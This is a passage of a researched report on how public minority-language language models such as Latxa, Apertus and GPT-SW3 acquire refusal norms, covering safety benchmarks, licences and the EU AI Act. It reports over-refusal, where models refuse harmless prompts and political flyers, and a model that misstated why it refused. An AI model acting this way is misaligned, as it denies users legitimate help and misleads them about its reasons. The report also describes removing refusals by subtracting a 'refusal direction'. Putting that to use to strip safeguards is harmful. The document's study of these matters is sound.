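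In Catalan, the small Apertus went from 17.0% unsafe answers to 1.4%, while its false refusals rose from 5.1% to 22.2%. In Basque, its unsafe answers fell from 14.9% to 4.3% and its false refusals barely rose. The Basque result looks like the better trade-off, but it could also mean that the model's new tendency to refuse, rightly or wrongly, carried over to Catalan and Galician through Spanish, a close relative of both, and only partly to Basque and Welsh. The Hausa result fits that explanation, since unsafe answers rose slightly, from 10.1% to 11.1%.

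The local prompts support it too. These are the percentages of them that got unsafe answers:

| Language | Qwen | Llama | Apertus 70B | Apertus 8B | Apertus 1.5 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 0.0 | 0.0 | 8.0 | 20.0 | 8.1 |
| Catalan | 0.0 | 1.0 | 7.3 | 18.8 | 0.0 |
| Galician | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 18.0 | 2.0 |
| Icelandic | 0.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 14.2 | 7.1 |
| Irish | 0.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 13.9 | 6.7 |
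| Welsh | 0.0 | 0.8 | 8.2 | 14.8 | 9.6 |

Apertus 1.5 still gave unsafe answers to about 7% to 10% of local prompts in Basque, Icelandic, Irish and Welsh, but to hardly any in Catalan and Galician.

These figures are less precise than the translated ones. Most of the first five Basque percentages are multiples of 1/75, so the Basque set may have had as few as 75 local prompts. With 75 prompts, the uncertainty range for Apertus 8B's 20% would be about 12% to 30%, without accounting for requests that share an origin.

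The local prompts also come from different requests than the translated ones. Only about a quarter of the templates suited a local group or event, and presumably few of those concerned hacking, where Apertus 70B was weakest. That may be why Apertus 70B looks so much safer on the local prompts than on the translated ones. To measure how local detail affects a model, a team has to compare versions of the same request, as the researchers did in their 12-language experiment.

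### Whether refusals carry over from other languages

Most public teams can't write refusal examples in every language they serve, so they need to know how well refusals trained in one language carry over to others. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) studied this in 12 European languages in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*. Two of the three work at NASK, the Polish state institute that has agreed to test AI systems with OpenAI. None of the 12 is a minority language like Basque or Welsh, but Slovenian and Latvian have few enough speakers to make the results useful here.

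The researchers started with two Llama models from which somebody had already removed the refusals. The removal method compares a model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests, treats the average difference as a "refusal direction", and removes it from the model. Without it, the smaller Llama gave unsafe answers to 59% of harmful prompts and the larger one to 68%. The researchers then taught the models to refuse again by preference training on a dataset they called RefusEU, with a refusal as the better answer and a harmful reply as the worse one.

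Varying the languages in the training data showed how far the new refusals spread. The test had 1,400 harmful prompts per language. The last two columns give the average violation rate in Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian, the six languages with the fewest resources.

| Languages in training | Examples | Llama 8B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 | 34,668 | 6.0% | 0.8% |
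| The six larger languages | 17,334 | 3.9% | 5.2% |
| English only | 2,889 | 3.3% | 9.1% |
| All except English | 31,779 | 2.9% | 2.9% |

Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that English training alone is not enough. That seems right for the 70B model, which gave unsafe answers to 19.8% of the Slovenian prompts after English-only training, against 1.5% after training in all 12 languages. But English-only training used a twelfth as many examples, so part of the gap may come from having less training data.

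The 8B model is an exception to the general rule, since English-only training gave better results in the six languages than training in all 12. One possible reason is that the small model learned to refuse more crudely. The main tests couldn't detect that because they used harmful prompts, general knowledge questions and fluency ratings, but no harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. A model that refused anything resembling a crime would have scored very well on RefusEU.

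The ETH Zurich researchers also used part of MSafeTemp as training data, in 44 languages that include none of the six in the tables above. Violation rates fell almost as much in the 16 languages left out of training, ending at most 1.2 points higher than in the 44. A model can evidently learn to refuse in Basque or Welsh without examples in either language if its training covers enough others. A government could save a lot of work that way, but speakers of its language would get refusals that people chose for speakers of other languages.

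### Who decides what counts as harm

Every violation rate depends on somebody's definition of a violation. MSafeTemp takes its original harms from HarmBench, and Gemma wrote a "cultural card" for each language listing its sensitive groups, organisations, historical events and public figures. Google's Gemini checked the cards, and the researchers reviewed by hand only those for a few languages they knew.

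An OpenAI model then judged the answers. To see how much the choice of judge mattered, the researchers had two Meta models judge a sample again. OpenAI's judge had called 1,134 answers to harmful prompts unsafe, and Meta's Llama 3.3 agreed on only 523 of them. Nearly all the disagreements were over answers that helped only in part or had both good and bad uses. The judges agreed much more often on which answers were refusals, and they mostly agreed on whether training had made a model safer. But a ministry that switched judges could report a far lower violation rate even if the model hadn't changed.

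The researchers also asked people with professional experience in AI safety, content moderation or similar work to check the labels on the prompts. These raters submitted 15 sets of ratings in 11 languages. They agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "harmless" ones. They rejected 19% of the "harmless" labels and were unsure about or skipped the rest. Some thought that a fictional or softened request was still harmful. A native speaker may therefore support some of Apertus 1.5's refusals, which cover a quarter of the harmless twins. A model that refuses almost none of the twins may be answering requests that a native speaker would refuse.

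Nobody rated the prompts in Basque, Catalan, Galician, Icelandic, Irish or Welsh. Experts who shared a language could still disagree. The two Ukrainian raters gave the same verdict on 27 of 40 prompts.

Researchers also define harm by what they leave out. Lemofouet and colleagues dropped privacy violations, white-collar crime, copyright and animal abuse from their Hausa data because they considered these Western concerns or not important locally. They know northern Nigeria far better than the makers of an English test do. But Hausa speakers might still want a chatbot to refuse to help leak their private messages, and the test has no prompt that checks whether it does.

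A public body can deal with much of this before it tests any model. It could have roughly ten speakers, most of them not AI specialists, label each prompt as one a model should refuse or one it should answer. Prompts on which nearly all of them agree go into the two main sets. The rest form a contested set, for which the testers report how often each model refuses but don't judge whether the refusals are right. In Switzerland, the question about joining an assisted-dying organisation would probably go into the contested set, since the Swiss AI Charter doesn't settle it. A panel of speakers could start with the contested prompts and the models' answers to them.

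### Poor answers that don't count as refusals

Safety training can also make a model less useful without making it refuse. A model asked in Irish how people used to make poitín might reply with two vague sentences about copper stills, and a test that only counts refusals would count that reply as an answer.

Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, measured this loss by comparing models with versions of themselves whose refusals had been removed by the same method as in RefusEU. Both versions answered harmless questions that sound risky, and GPT-5-mini chose the more helpful answer. For a language L, they define

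cost(L) = share of comparisons in which the version without safety training wins

and subtract the English figure to see what speakers of L lose beyond what English speakers lose. Comparing each model with itself matters here. If a model writes poor Thai, both versions do, so the difference between them mostly reflects the safety training. The researchers also checked whether removing the refusals had damaged some languages more than others.

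One study tested four large models from Meta, Alibaba and Google in English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai, with 300 questions per language. Safety training generally reduced the models' usefulness more in the other languages than in English. In most of those languages it also protected users less, a "double penalty". Chinese speakers often got about the same protection as English speakers but still lost more usefulness. Qwen3 seemed to lose little usefulness in some languages, but only because its safety training hardly worked there.

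Refusals explained most of the loss on the hardest set of questions. On the two easier sets, the versions refused about equally often in most cases, and the loss came from answers that were less practical or covered less. Yoon and colleagues did not test a European minority language, and they relied on GPT-4o to translate the questions. But the method isn't specific to Asian languages. If Basque resembles Thai in this respect, Latxa's false refusal rate of zero would be a poor measure of how much help its users lose because of Meta's safety training.

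HiTZ could find out with a fairly small test. It would need a version of Latxa with the refusals removed, kept inside the research centre, and perhaps 200 harmless questions that sound risky. Basque speakers would pick the better answer without knowing which version it came from, as they did in the arena. A team that can't make such a version can at least have its reviewers rate answers to harmless questions as full, partial or empty, instead of just checking that the model didn't refuse.

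### Tests that public teams have made

Basque has the most material for testing refusals. HiTZ tested Latxa with 50 prompts, then published three safety datasets: GuardEUS (250 entries), SeGa (720) and IberRisk (about 15,000).

If all 250 GuardEUS entries were harmful prompts, the test could detect a rise in the violation rate from 10% to about 19% at the smallest. If half were harmless twins, the rate would have to reach about 23%. Either version could catch a model that stopped refusing harmful prompts after an update, but not a gradual decline. IberRisk is large enough to detect much smaller changes, but people can't read 15,000 answers each time a model changes, so an AI judge would have to do most of the scoring. Given how much OpenAI's and Meta's judges disagreed, Basque speakers should score a few hundred of the same answers before HiTZ relies on an AI judge.

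Publishing a test lets anyone repeat it, but developers may then train on it, either deliberately or because it ends up in their web data. A public body can publish most of its prompts and keep a comparable set private. If a model does much better on the published prompts than on the private ones, it was probably trained on them.

BBQ tests for social stereotypes, which refusal tests miss. A model can refuse every harmful request and still assume that the older colleague couldn't use the computer. BasqBBQ adapts the test for the Basque Country. Translation alone isn't enough, because the original relies on American stereotypes and on names that signal American ethnic groups. The adapters have to decide which stereotypes people in the Basque Country would recognise and replace or drop the others. Leaving in an unfamiliar stereotype makes the results misleading, because a model will look unbiased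 if that stereotype never appeared in its Basque training text.

BBQ's answers are fixed, so no judge has to interpret what the model wrote, and a team can rerun the test after every update with only some computing time. That makes it a good routine check, though it can't show how a model describes a migrant when asked for a story.

The developers of the Irish leaderboard could add the Irish prompts in MSafeTemp to their existing safety test. Fluent speakers would first need to check the 200 requests and their harmless counterparts, which nobody has done in Irish, and add a few dozen pairs of their own on subjects that a Google model would not have included on Ireland's card.

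## Release conditions, licences and legal duties

A model's publisher can also limit how people use it by choosing who may download it and making them accept a licence. These limits bind the organisation that runs the model, but they don't change what the model writes. People who chat with it may never hear of the limits.

GPT-SW3, AI Sweden's Swedish model, relied on such limits more than any other model described so far, and most of its written norms were in its licence. It was trained from scratch, so it inherited no refusals from a vendor's model, and its makers report no safety training of their own.

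### Who could use GPT-SW3

AI Sweden, the national centre for applied AI, built GPT-SW3 with the research institute RISE and WASP, a research programme funded by the private Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation. Vinnova, the state innovation agency, provided public funding. *GPT-SW3* (Ekgren, Cuba Gyllensten and colleagues, 2024) describes models ranging from 126 million to 40 billion parameters. About 35% of the training data was Swedish and 23% English, and most of the rest was in other Nordic languages.

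In January 2023 AI Sweden offered the GPT-SW3 models to vetted applicants only. Gillblad (2023) explains in *GPT-SW3 Pre-release* that AI Sweden limited access because people could use the models to write hateful or misleading text, and because the models might repeat sensitive information or biases from their training data. It still gave some people access because, according to Gillblad, it could learn how to deal with these problems only if people tried the models on real work.

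AI Sweden's *GPT-SW3 license* required applicants to belong to a Nordic company, university or public body and to describe what they wanted to do. Anyone applying as an individual also had to show a recent piece of work, such as an article or some code. Users had to give feedback and report anyone else they gave access to.

The licence for GPT-SW3, a Swedish public model, is a modified Responsible AI License (RAIL). This type of licence lets people use and change a model but lists forbidden uses, and anyone who passes the model on must impose the same list on the next user. GPT-SW3's list had 13 entries. Few people would object to the bans on harming children or harassment, but others were policy choices. Users could not use the model for medical advice or for fully automated decisions that damage someone's legal rights. They also could not use it to produce information for policing, immigration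 or asylum cases, so the Swedish Migration Agency could not have used it to summarise an asylum file.

AI Sweden chose these terms, and its announcement mentions no consultation about them. Although the team avoided using a vendor's model, it still borrowed its norms from abroad. The list's 13 entries closely follow those in the licence for BLOOM, a model by the international research project BigScience.

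### What the feedback changed

Ekgren and colleagues report that the restricted release of GPT-SW3 lasted about six months and showed "no significant flaws or adversarial effects". That release was announced on 23 January 2023, almost ten months before AI Sweden opened the models to everyone on 16 November. In *Open release of GPT-SW3*, Sahlgren (2023) cites users' feedback as the basis for opening the models.

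AI Sweden has published very little of the feedback. Its slides, *Building GPT-SW3*, quote two participants. One was grateful for the democratisation of language models, and the other thought that models an organisation can run on its own computers would matter a great deal to government. Ekgren and colleagues also found demand for such models in a separate validation project, in which public bodies, companies and researchers tried GPT-SW3 on tasks such as summarising and sorting text.

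So the feedback helped change who could get the models, but there is no published case of a complaint leading AI Sweden to retrain a model or drop a dataset. That isn't surprising given who took part. Professionals testing a summarising tool will notice when it invents a fact, but they are less likely to ask it about self-harm or the far right.

"No significant flaws" is also hard to interpret without knowing how many testers there were or what problems they reported. AI Sweden's *gpt-sw3-1.3b-instruct*, the description of one of the smaller models, warns of stereotypes and of hateful, violent and sexual output. Either the testers rarely encountered such output, or AI Sweden expected it and didn't count it as significant.

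Under the new licence (AI Sweden, 2023), anyone may use the model, even commercially, but must follow an acceptable use policy. Adapted versions carry the same terms. Lindholmen Science Park, which hosts AI Sweden and acts as licensor, can change the terms and can end the licence of a user who breaks them. This is considerably stricter than Apache 2, a standard software licence with no forbidden uses, although Ekgren and colleagues describe the new licence as a slightly modified version of it. The European Open Source AI Index (2026) classes the new licence as another modified RAIL.

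The new licence replaces the old one's 13 forbidden uses with a reference to guidelines that it doesn't set out and that the licensor may revise. A Swedish council would find it harder to tell what the new licence prohibits.

Access to at least one of the models has since narrowed again. In April 2026, AI Sweden's *GPT-SW3* page still offered the models to any individual, company or government agency. By July, anyone requesting the 1.3-billion-parameter instruct model had to belong to a European university or research organisation and use it only for research. In the model's description, AI Sweden gives no reason for the restriction. A public body that didn't keep a copy of an openly released model may therefore be unable to get it three years later.

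### Norms in GPT-SW3's instruction data

AI Sweden added instruct versions in April 2023, while access was still restricted. Their training examples came from four sources:

| Source | What it contributed | Language |
|---|---|---|
| Dolly | Requests and answers by Databricks employees | English, translated into Swedish and Danish |
| Open Assistant | Conversations written by volunteers | English, translated into Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic |
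| Open Instruction Generalist (OIG) | Selected sets of dialogue, mathematics, database queries, contracts and essays | English |
| FASS | Material based on the Swedish reference work on medicines | Swedish |

GPT-SW3's own base models did the translating, so the Swedish wording did not come from a vendor's model. But the OIG selection includes Unnatural Instructions and dialogues from SODA, which their creators generated with OpenAI models. GPT-SW3 was therefore trained partly on answers from a vendor's models, as Apertus was later.

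Judging by their names, none of the selected OIG sets is a safety collection. Two build on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the text. These two sets probably trained the model to indicate when a passage doesn't contain the answer, which is a useful norm but has little to do with harmful requests.

FASS was the only source that AI Sweden compiled specially for GPT-SW3. Training on questions about medicines presumably makes a model more willing to answer them, but the licence in force at the time prohibited medical advice. A patient using a chatbot built on GPT-SW3 would have had no way to know that its medical advice broke the terms.

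Ekgren and colleagues tested how well the models predict Nordic text and perform on English benchmarks. They report no refusal tests, so neither AI Sweden nor its users had a measure of the norms the models learned from these examples.

### Sweden after GPT-SW3

AI Sweden soon went back to using vendors' models. Its *Models & Resources* describes a strategy of building large models with European partners while adapting existing open ones for Swedish organisations. The adapted models include Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, which AI Sweden trained further on the Nordic text it had collected for GPT-SW3. Training the instruct version took 12 hours and used a dataset from a group called 42labs. AI Sweden leaves "any necessary guardrails" to the organisations that use the models.

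In February 2026 the Swedish government and the Wallenberg Foundation launched the SE.LLMA project. Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation's *New Initiative Aims to Give Sweden Its Own Large-Scale AI Language Model* (2026) puts the funding at up to SEK 40 million, or roughly €4 million. Most of the money is private, but the state will supply public data. In The Star's *Sweden to develop home-grown AI model in Swedish* (2026), Prime Minister Ulf Kristersson argues that language models carry "history, culture, traditions, values" and shape how people interpret information.

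The project plans to get Swedish values into the model mostly by training it on Swedish books and journalism. As with Latxa, that should affect the model's refusals less than later training will. NSC's *SELLMA* (2026), the project's application for supercomputer time, includes instruction tuning and preference training of models with 8 billion and about 70 to 120 billion parameters. It doesn't specify who will judge which answers are better.

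WASP's *SE.LLMA* confirms that the team will adapt open European models instead of training from scratch. The Swiss model Apertus would qualify, and if the team chose its instruct version, Swedish users would inherit norms based on the Swiss charter. WASP also promises to evaluate how well the models handle Swedish "societal principles, and norms".

Publishers, authors and news media have a clearer role in SE.LLMA than ordinary speakers do. Rights holders sit on the steering group with the universities, keep their copyright and expect payment if the models become commercial products. That is fair, since their work makes the models Swedish, but a newspaper editor has no particular mandate to settle what a chatbot may discuss with a teenager. The planned reference group on ethics and society can presumably advise but not decide.

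The Swedish government has given a national coordinator until 30 April 2029 to speed up the development of Swedish models. Its directive, Regeringen's *En nationell samordnare för svenska språkmodeller* (2026), argues that such models give Swedish values more influence over what AI writes and could help detect foreign influence campaigns. The coordinator is to examine data, copyright, cooperation and whether the state should maintain models long term. The directive includes ethics among the considerations but does not ask the coordinator to write down the values.

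The National Library of Sweden (Kungliga biblioteket) has concentrated on access. Its *Analys och förberedelse för en bredare användning av Kungl. bibliotekets språkmodeller* proposes that publicly funded Swedish models should have open weights wherever possible. Libraries often can't share copyrighted or sensitive text, but they can share a model trained on it for others to build on. Several universities also asked the library for standard documentation of a model's training data, limitations and any later training. Documentation of the later training would show where the model's refusals came from.

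### What a starting model's licence requires

A team that adapts a vendor's model needs the vendor's permission to publish the result, and can't give its users more rights than it received. If the vendor prohibits a use, the team generally has to include the prohibition in its own licence. A Basque school can therefore be bound by rules written by a company in California, even if the team has retrained the model to behave differently.

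The main conditions for the models behind Latxa and the Welsh UK-LLM are these:

| Condition | Llama 3.1 Community License | Apache 2.0, for Qwen3.5-4B | NVIDIA Open Model License |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give recipients the licence | Yes, section 1(b)(i) | Yes, section 4(a) | Yes, section 3 |
| Credit and naming | "Built with Llama", and a name that starts with "Llama", section 1(b)(i) | Mark changed files and keep existing notices, section 4(b)–(d) | A notice that credits NVIDIA, section 3 |
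| Forbidden uses | Meta's acceptable use policy, section 1(b)(iv) | None | NVIDIA's terms on trustworthy AI, section 2 |
| Limit on large companies | Separate licence above 700 million monthly users, section 2 | None | None |

Meta's policy prohibits the unlicensed practice of medicine or law, and uses that facilitate dangerous activities, such as those involving illegal drugs. A Basque charity that advises drug users on reducing risks would have to work out whether Meta allows it to use Latxa. The Basque Government, which helped pay for the model, can't grant the charity an exception.

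The naming clause, which requires a model's name to start with "Llama", also covers models trained on Llama's output. HiTZ used a million examples that Llama had generated, and if it trained a Qwen model on them, that model's name would have to start with "Llama" too. The name of HiTZ's largest model, Latxa Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, credits Meta but puts the Basque name first, while Orai's Llama-eus follows the clause exactly.

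Under Apache 2.0, HiTZ has almost no licence conditions to pass on when it adapts the small Qwen model, and it could choose whether to add its own list of forbidden uses. Alibaba's licences vary between models, however, so a team has to check the licence of the exact model it downloads. The 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, for example, has its own licence, with a limit of 100 million monthly users and a requirement to credit Qwen.

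The Welsh team had to follow both NVIDIA's and Meta's terms for one of its models, because NVIDIA had built Llama Nemotron Super on Meta's Llama. Unusually, NVIDIA's licence ends automatically if the user disables or weakens a safety guardrail without replacing it with a substantially similar one.

It isn't clear whether a refusal that NVIDIA trained into a model counts as a guardrail. If it does, a Welsh team that replaced NVIDIA's refusals with rules written by Welsh speakers would need to show that the new rules were similar enough. A team could also breach the condition by accident, because training in a new language can weaken refusals. This seems to have happened in the smaller Latxa model. Newer Nemotron models have different terms, so the condition may not affect the next Welsh version.

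The acceptable use policy for Meta's Llama 4 withholds the licence from individuals and companies based in the European Union. A team in San Sebastián or Galway would therefore need to use a different model, although one in Cardiff or Zurich can adapt Llama 4.

### The EU's rules for modified models

The European Union's AI Act puts duties on the provider of a *general-purpose AI model*, one that can perform a wide range of tasks. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission suggests treating a language model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ calculations. GPT-SW3 shows how fine that line can be. A common estimate of training compute is

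compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For the largest GPT-SW3 model, which has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 372 billion tokens, this gives 0.9 × 10²³. Using AI Sweden's figures for processor-hours and speed instead gives about 1.2 × 10²³.

A team that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified model only if it changes the model significantly. The guidelines count a change as significant if it takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the team can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²³ floating-point operations, or a third of 10²⁵ for the very large models that the Act treats as a systemic risk.

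The 70-billion-parameter Latxa is nowhere near the threshold. Meta trained the original Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens:

original compute ≈ 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴

threshold = 6.3 × 10²⁴ / 3 = 2.1 × 10²⁴

HiTZ used about 16,000 processor-hours. An NVIDIA A100, the type of processor in the Leonardo supercomputer, can do at most about 3.12 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second, so

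Latxa's compute ≤ 16,000 × 3,600 × 3.12 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 1.8 × 10²²

That is less than 1% of the threshold, and the true figure is lower because processors never run at full speed. Even the 900,000 processor-hours HiTZ received through EuroHPC would reach only about half the threshold on the same processors. No Basque, Irish or Welsh team is likely to become a provider by adapting a large model.

A team that did cross the line would have four duties under Article 53 of the Act:

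- keep technical documentation for the authorities, including how it trained and tested the model
- give information to companies that build on the model
- have a policy for complying with copyright law
- publish a summary of the training data

These duties would cover only the modification, so HiTZ would have to document its Basque training but not Meta's original work. Models under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two duties unless they pose a systemic risk. Under the guidelines, a licence that restricts use to research or limits the number of users doesn't qualify. A developer adapting Llama to Basque would probably not be exempt because of Llama's 700-million-user clause, even though the Basque Country has only about two million people.

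The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments meant mainly to delay the rules for high-risk AI systems. As proposed, it did not change the four duties in Article 53.

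Compute is a sensible measure of how much a team has changed a model's abilities, but a poor measure of changes to its norms. Orai added Meta's refusals to a Basque model by arithmetic, without any training, and researchers can remove a model's refusals with almost as little compute. Neither change would use anywhere near a third of the original compute. A public team can therefore reverse what a model refuses without the Act requiring it to tell anyone.

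Crossing the threshold wouldn't help users much either. The technical documentation must cover the main design choices and what the model is meant to optimise, but providers give it to the authorities on request, not to users. Only providers of systemic-risk models have to assess and reduce systemic risks.

A funder could also use the grant agreement to require the team to publish the documentation in the local language, including the refusal results before and after adaptation and a list of the uses that the vendor's licence prohibits. The team already has most of this information, so writing it up would take a few days.

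### Wales and Switzerland

The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to a model that people use only in Britain, and the United Kingdom has no equivalent law. General laws on data protection and equality still apply. Welsh speakers also have a right that most speakers of small languages lack. Under the Welsh Language (Wales) Measure 2011, public bodies can be required to treat Welsh no less favourably than English, and a commissioner can investigate complaints. If a council's chatbot refuses a harmless question in Welsh but answers it in English, a Welsh speaker may have grounds for a complaint, even if another organisation trained the model to refuse.

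Switzerland has no general AI law either. In February 2025 its government decided to ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI and to change Swiss law mainly sector by sector, with a draft due by the end of 2026. Developers in both countries must still follow the AI Act if they offer a model in the European Union. The larger Apertus model has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which puts its training compute well above the 10²³ threshold. The Swiss team has published a summary of its training data for the EU. Romansh speakers can use it to see which texts the model learned from, but the Act doesn't require the team to publish what the model refuses in Romansh.

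## Running a public service and changing the starting model

Licences and the AI Act mostly bind whoever publishes a model. Chatbot users depend more on whoever runs the website, who can rewrite the system prompt, add a filter or put a different model behind the same name. Latxa is a good case for studying a model in use, because Basque public bodies help pay for it and also offer it to the public.

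### Who runs Latxa

The clearest account of latxa.eu's operator is EuroHPC JU's description of a computing grant, *Improving the linguistic proficiency of the public open LLM for Basque*. According to the description, EJIE, the Basque Government's own IT company, and researchers at the University of the Basque Country developed latxa.eu for citizens and developers, with the government's support. In February 2026, EJIE received 129,621 node-hours over six months on MareNostrum 5, a supercomputer in Barcelona, to build a new model with about 70 billion parameters. Each node has four processors, so the grant comes to about 518,000 processor-hours, more than 30 times what HiTZ used for its first chat model of that size. EJIE is to run the new model on its own computers. The stated goal is to improve the model's Basque without losing other skills, and the description doesn't mention refusals.

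HiTZ gives a different address for the chatbot on its own website, and neither organisation explains how the two services are related. HiTZ's *Results*, a page listing the centre's models and tools, describes the chatbot as "available for testing", but its use has grown beyond a research demonstration. Berria reported in November 2026 that Latxa had more than 4,000 registered users, who together had averaged about 300 conversations and 500 translations a day over the previous month.

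None of these accounts includes a system prompt, a list of content rules or a way to complain about a refusal. The only contact on HiTZ's page is for developers who want to connect their software to the models. The operators may have terms of use and may answer complaints by email, but a Basque speaker wouldn't learn that from the newspaper or from HiTZ's list.

*Recommendations for Users in the Use of Chatbots with Artificial Intelligence*, a checklist from Spain's data protection agency (AEPD), advises people to look for a legal notice that identifies who is responsible for their data, and for information on whether the chatbot keeps learning from conversations. The second item matters for Latxa, since Naiara Perez, one of its developers, told Berria that people can help improve the model by using it.

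EJIE already publishes similar information about other data it holds. The accounting entry in its *Transparency portal* names EJIE as the responsible body, lists who receives the documents and sets a retention period of six years for most of them. But these rules concern personal data, so a chatbot could comply with all of them without anyone being responsible for what it refuses.

The same kind of page could cover behaviour norms. It would need to list the current system prompt, any filters, the exact version of the model and its starting model, and the official responsible, and to include a complaint form. The workload would be small, since there would be three complaints a day if 1% of Latxa's conversations led to a complaint about a refusal.

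The responsible official would probably have to come from EJIE or the government. The Basque Government's strategy for AI in the public sector, *Estrategia de Gobierno de la IA*, includes guiding principles and a map of roles and functions, so it would be a natural place to assign the job. EJIE has a director of transformation and AI, Iratxe Montoya. The programme for Euskarabildua's October 2026 conference, *Adimen Artifiziala herriaren zerbitzura*, listed her on the infrastructure panel and HiTZ's director on the models and data panel. If the two organisations divide the work like that, refusals could easily end up being neither's responsibility.

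Other products now depend on Latxa. EITB's *Presentan BAAI.EUS, una innovadora herramienta para crear páginas web en euskera* (2026) introduces BAAI.EUS, the first practical application built on the model, which lets shopkeepers and small businesses make a website in Basque without programming. If BAAI.EUS refused to write a page for a sex shop, the owner would presumably complain to the tool's makers, who may not have known that Latxa would refuse.

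### What a system prompt can change

The system prompt and the user's request both affect how likely the model is to give each possible answer:

p(answer | system prompt, request; W)

An operator who edits the system prompt changes these probabilities, but the model's weights, W, stay the same until somebody retrains or alters the model.

How much a new system prompt can lower a model's refusal rate depends on how strongly the weights favour refusal. Suppose a model refuses one request 60% of the time and another 99.9% of the time, and a new line in the system prompt cuts the odds of refusal to a tenth in both cases. The first refusal rate falls to about 13%, but the second only to about 99%. An operator can often settle cases where the model sometimes refuses and sometimes complies, but may hardly affect a refusal that the vendor trained in thoroughly.

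The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) documents a real refusal of this kind. The Board independently reviews Meta's content decisions. In March 2026 it asked Meta's Llama 4 Maverick five times for a protest flyer criticising China's president, Xi Jinping. The model refused each time, even though the system prompt told it to follow the user's instructions exactly. In one refusal it wrote that such material can be "viewed as sensitive or illegal in certain jurisdictions, including China", although the Board had sent the request from Australia. Under the same system prompt, the model wrote every flyer the Board requested against Donald Trump, King Charles and Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan.

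A more specific instruction, such as one allowing users to criticise any politician, might have worked. The Board used one general system prompt throughout, so its study doesn't show how much a better-worded prompt could achieve. If prompting fails, the operator has to train the model further or start from a different one.

Adding a refusal is probably easier than removing one. An operator could instruct Latxa to decline all questions about elections, and users couldn't tell that rule from a refusal trained into the model. Asking the chatbot wouldn't help. The Board warns that a model's explanation is not a reliable guide to why it refused. One reason Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 gave for refusing to write a flyer against Erdoğan was that it couldn't make such material about any political figure in any country. But it wrote all ten flyers the Board requested against Trump and King Charles.

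The operator can find out what causes a refusal by running the request again without the system prompt, and then without any filter (a separate program that blocks certain requests or answers). The Board turned off Google's and Microsoft's filters to test only the models. If the model still refuses, the cause is in the weights. Because Latxa's weights are public, outsiders can do part of this check if they know which version the website uses.

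They would have to check the translation service separately. Aranberri Monasterio explains that its button leads to a version of Latxa that has extra training in translation and only translates. People use the service more often than the chatbot, and HiTZ chose its 21 languages, which include Arabic, Romanian, Urdu and Bengali, partly for migrants in the Basque Country. A tenant in Bilbao who receives a threatening letter may need an exact translation into Urdu, and a refusal meant to stop a chatbot from writing threats would harm that tenant.

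### From Llama to Qwen

HiTZ has changed Latxa's starting model several times:

| Published | Starting model | Vendor |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Llama 2 | Meta |
| 2025 | Llama 3.1 Instruct | Meta |
| 12 December 2025 | Qwen3-VL, 4 billion parameters | Alibaba |
| 19 February 2026 | Qwen3-VL, 32 billion parameters | Alibaba |
| 24 June 2026 | Qwen3.5, 4 billion parameters | Alibaba |

The dates of the first two Qwen versions come from a company that hosts open models, in Featherless' *Latxa-Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct* (2025) and Featherless' *Latxa-Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct* (2026).

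The 2025 change probably affected refusals the most, although the vendor stayed the same. In HiTZ's *Informe anual 2025*, director Eneko Agirre writes that the team adapted Latxa to converse with people that year. That chat version started with the refusal behaviour of Meta's model, and the Qwen versions, which HiTZ adapted by the same method, start with that of Alibaba's.

The Llama versions are still available, and the Qwen ones may not be what most people use. Berria doesn't name the starting model of Latxa 3, which HiTZ launched in November 2026. EuroHPC JU doesn't name one for EJIE's new model either, though that model's size would fit Llama or the Swiss model Apertus. Users therefore can't find out from either account whether Latxa's refusals come from a model made in California, Hangzhou or Switzerland.

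In the model card, the description published with the June version, HiTZ again points to its carefully chosen training text but warns that the model "can potentially carry the same bias, risk and limitations" as Qwen. An operator can't do much with this warning because HiTZ doesn't specify the biases. HiTZ also discourages using the model in production without a proper risk assessment, which leaves that work to the operator.

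HiTZ had good reasons to change its starting model. On the 16 tests in Basque reported in the model card, the adapted Qwen model averages 71.4%, compared with 58.7% for the original Qwen and 66.9% for HiTZ's previous model of the same size, from December. The newer starting model helped add 4.5 points in about six months. The Qwen versions can also read images. But none of the 16 tests measures refusals or political answers.

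Independent comparisons also focus on language. In May 2026 the developer xezpeleta described EvalEU, a ranking that shows whether new models match Latxa in Basque. A team that followed such a ranking would have a reason to change its starting model every few months, and each change could bring in another vendor's norms. Neither HiTZ's card nor Berria's report mentions anyone outside the team approving a change.

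### How models differ on political requests

The Oversight Board's study suggests what might change. It covered ten models and ten places. Five of the places (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities. The other five (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States) have no such laws or hardly enforce them. For each place, the Board picked four targets, such as the president or the government as a whole, and asked the models for a critical flyer and a satirical limerick about each. It made every request five times.

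On average, the models refused 14% of the requests about the permissive places and 34% of those about the restrictive ones. After allowing for differences between models, places and targets, the Board estimated that the odds of a refusal were 8.6 times as high for the restrictive places. The uncertainty range is wide, from about 3 to 27, partly because the study covered only ten places.

These are the percentages of flyers and limericks that eight of the models refused:

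| Model | Vendor | Permissive places | Restrictive places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 0 | 30 |
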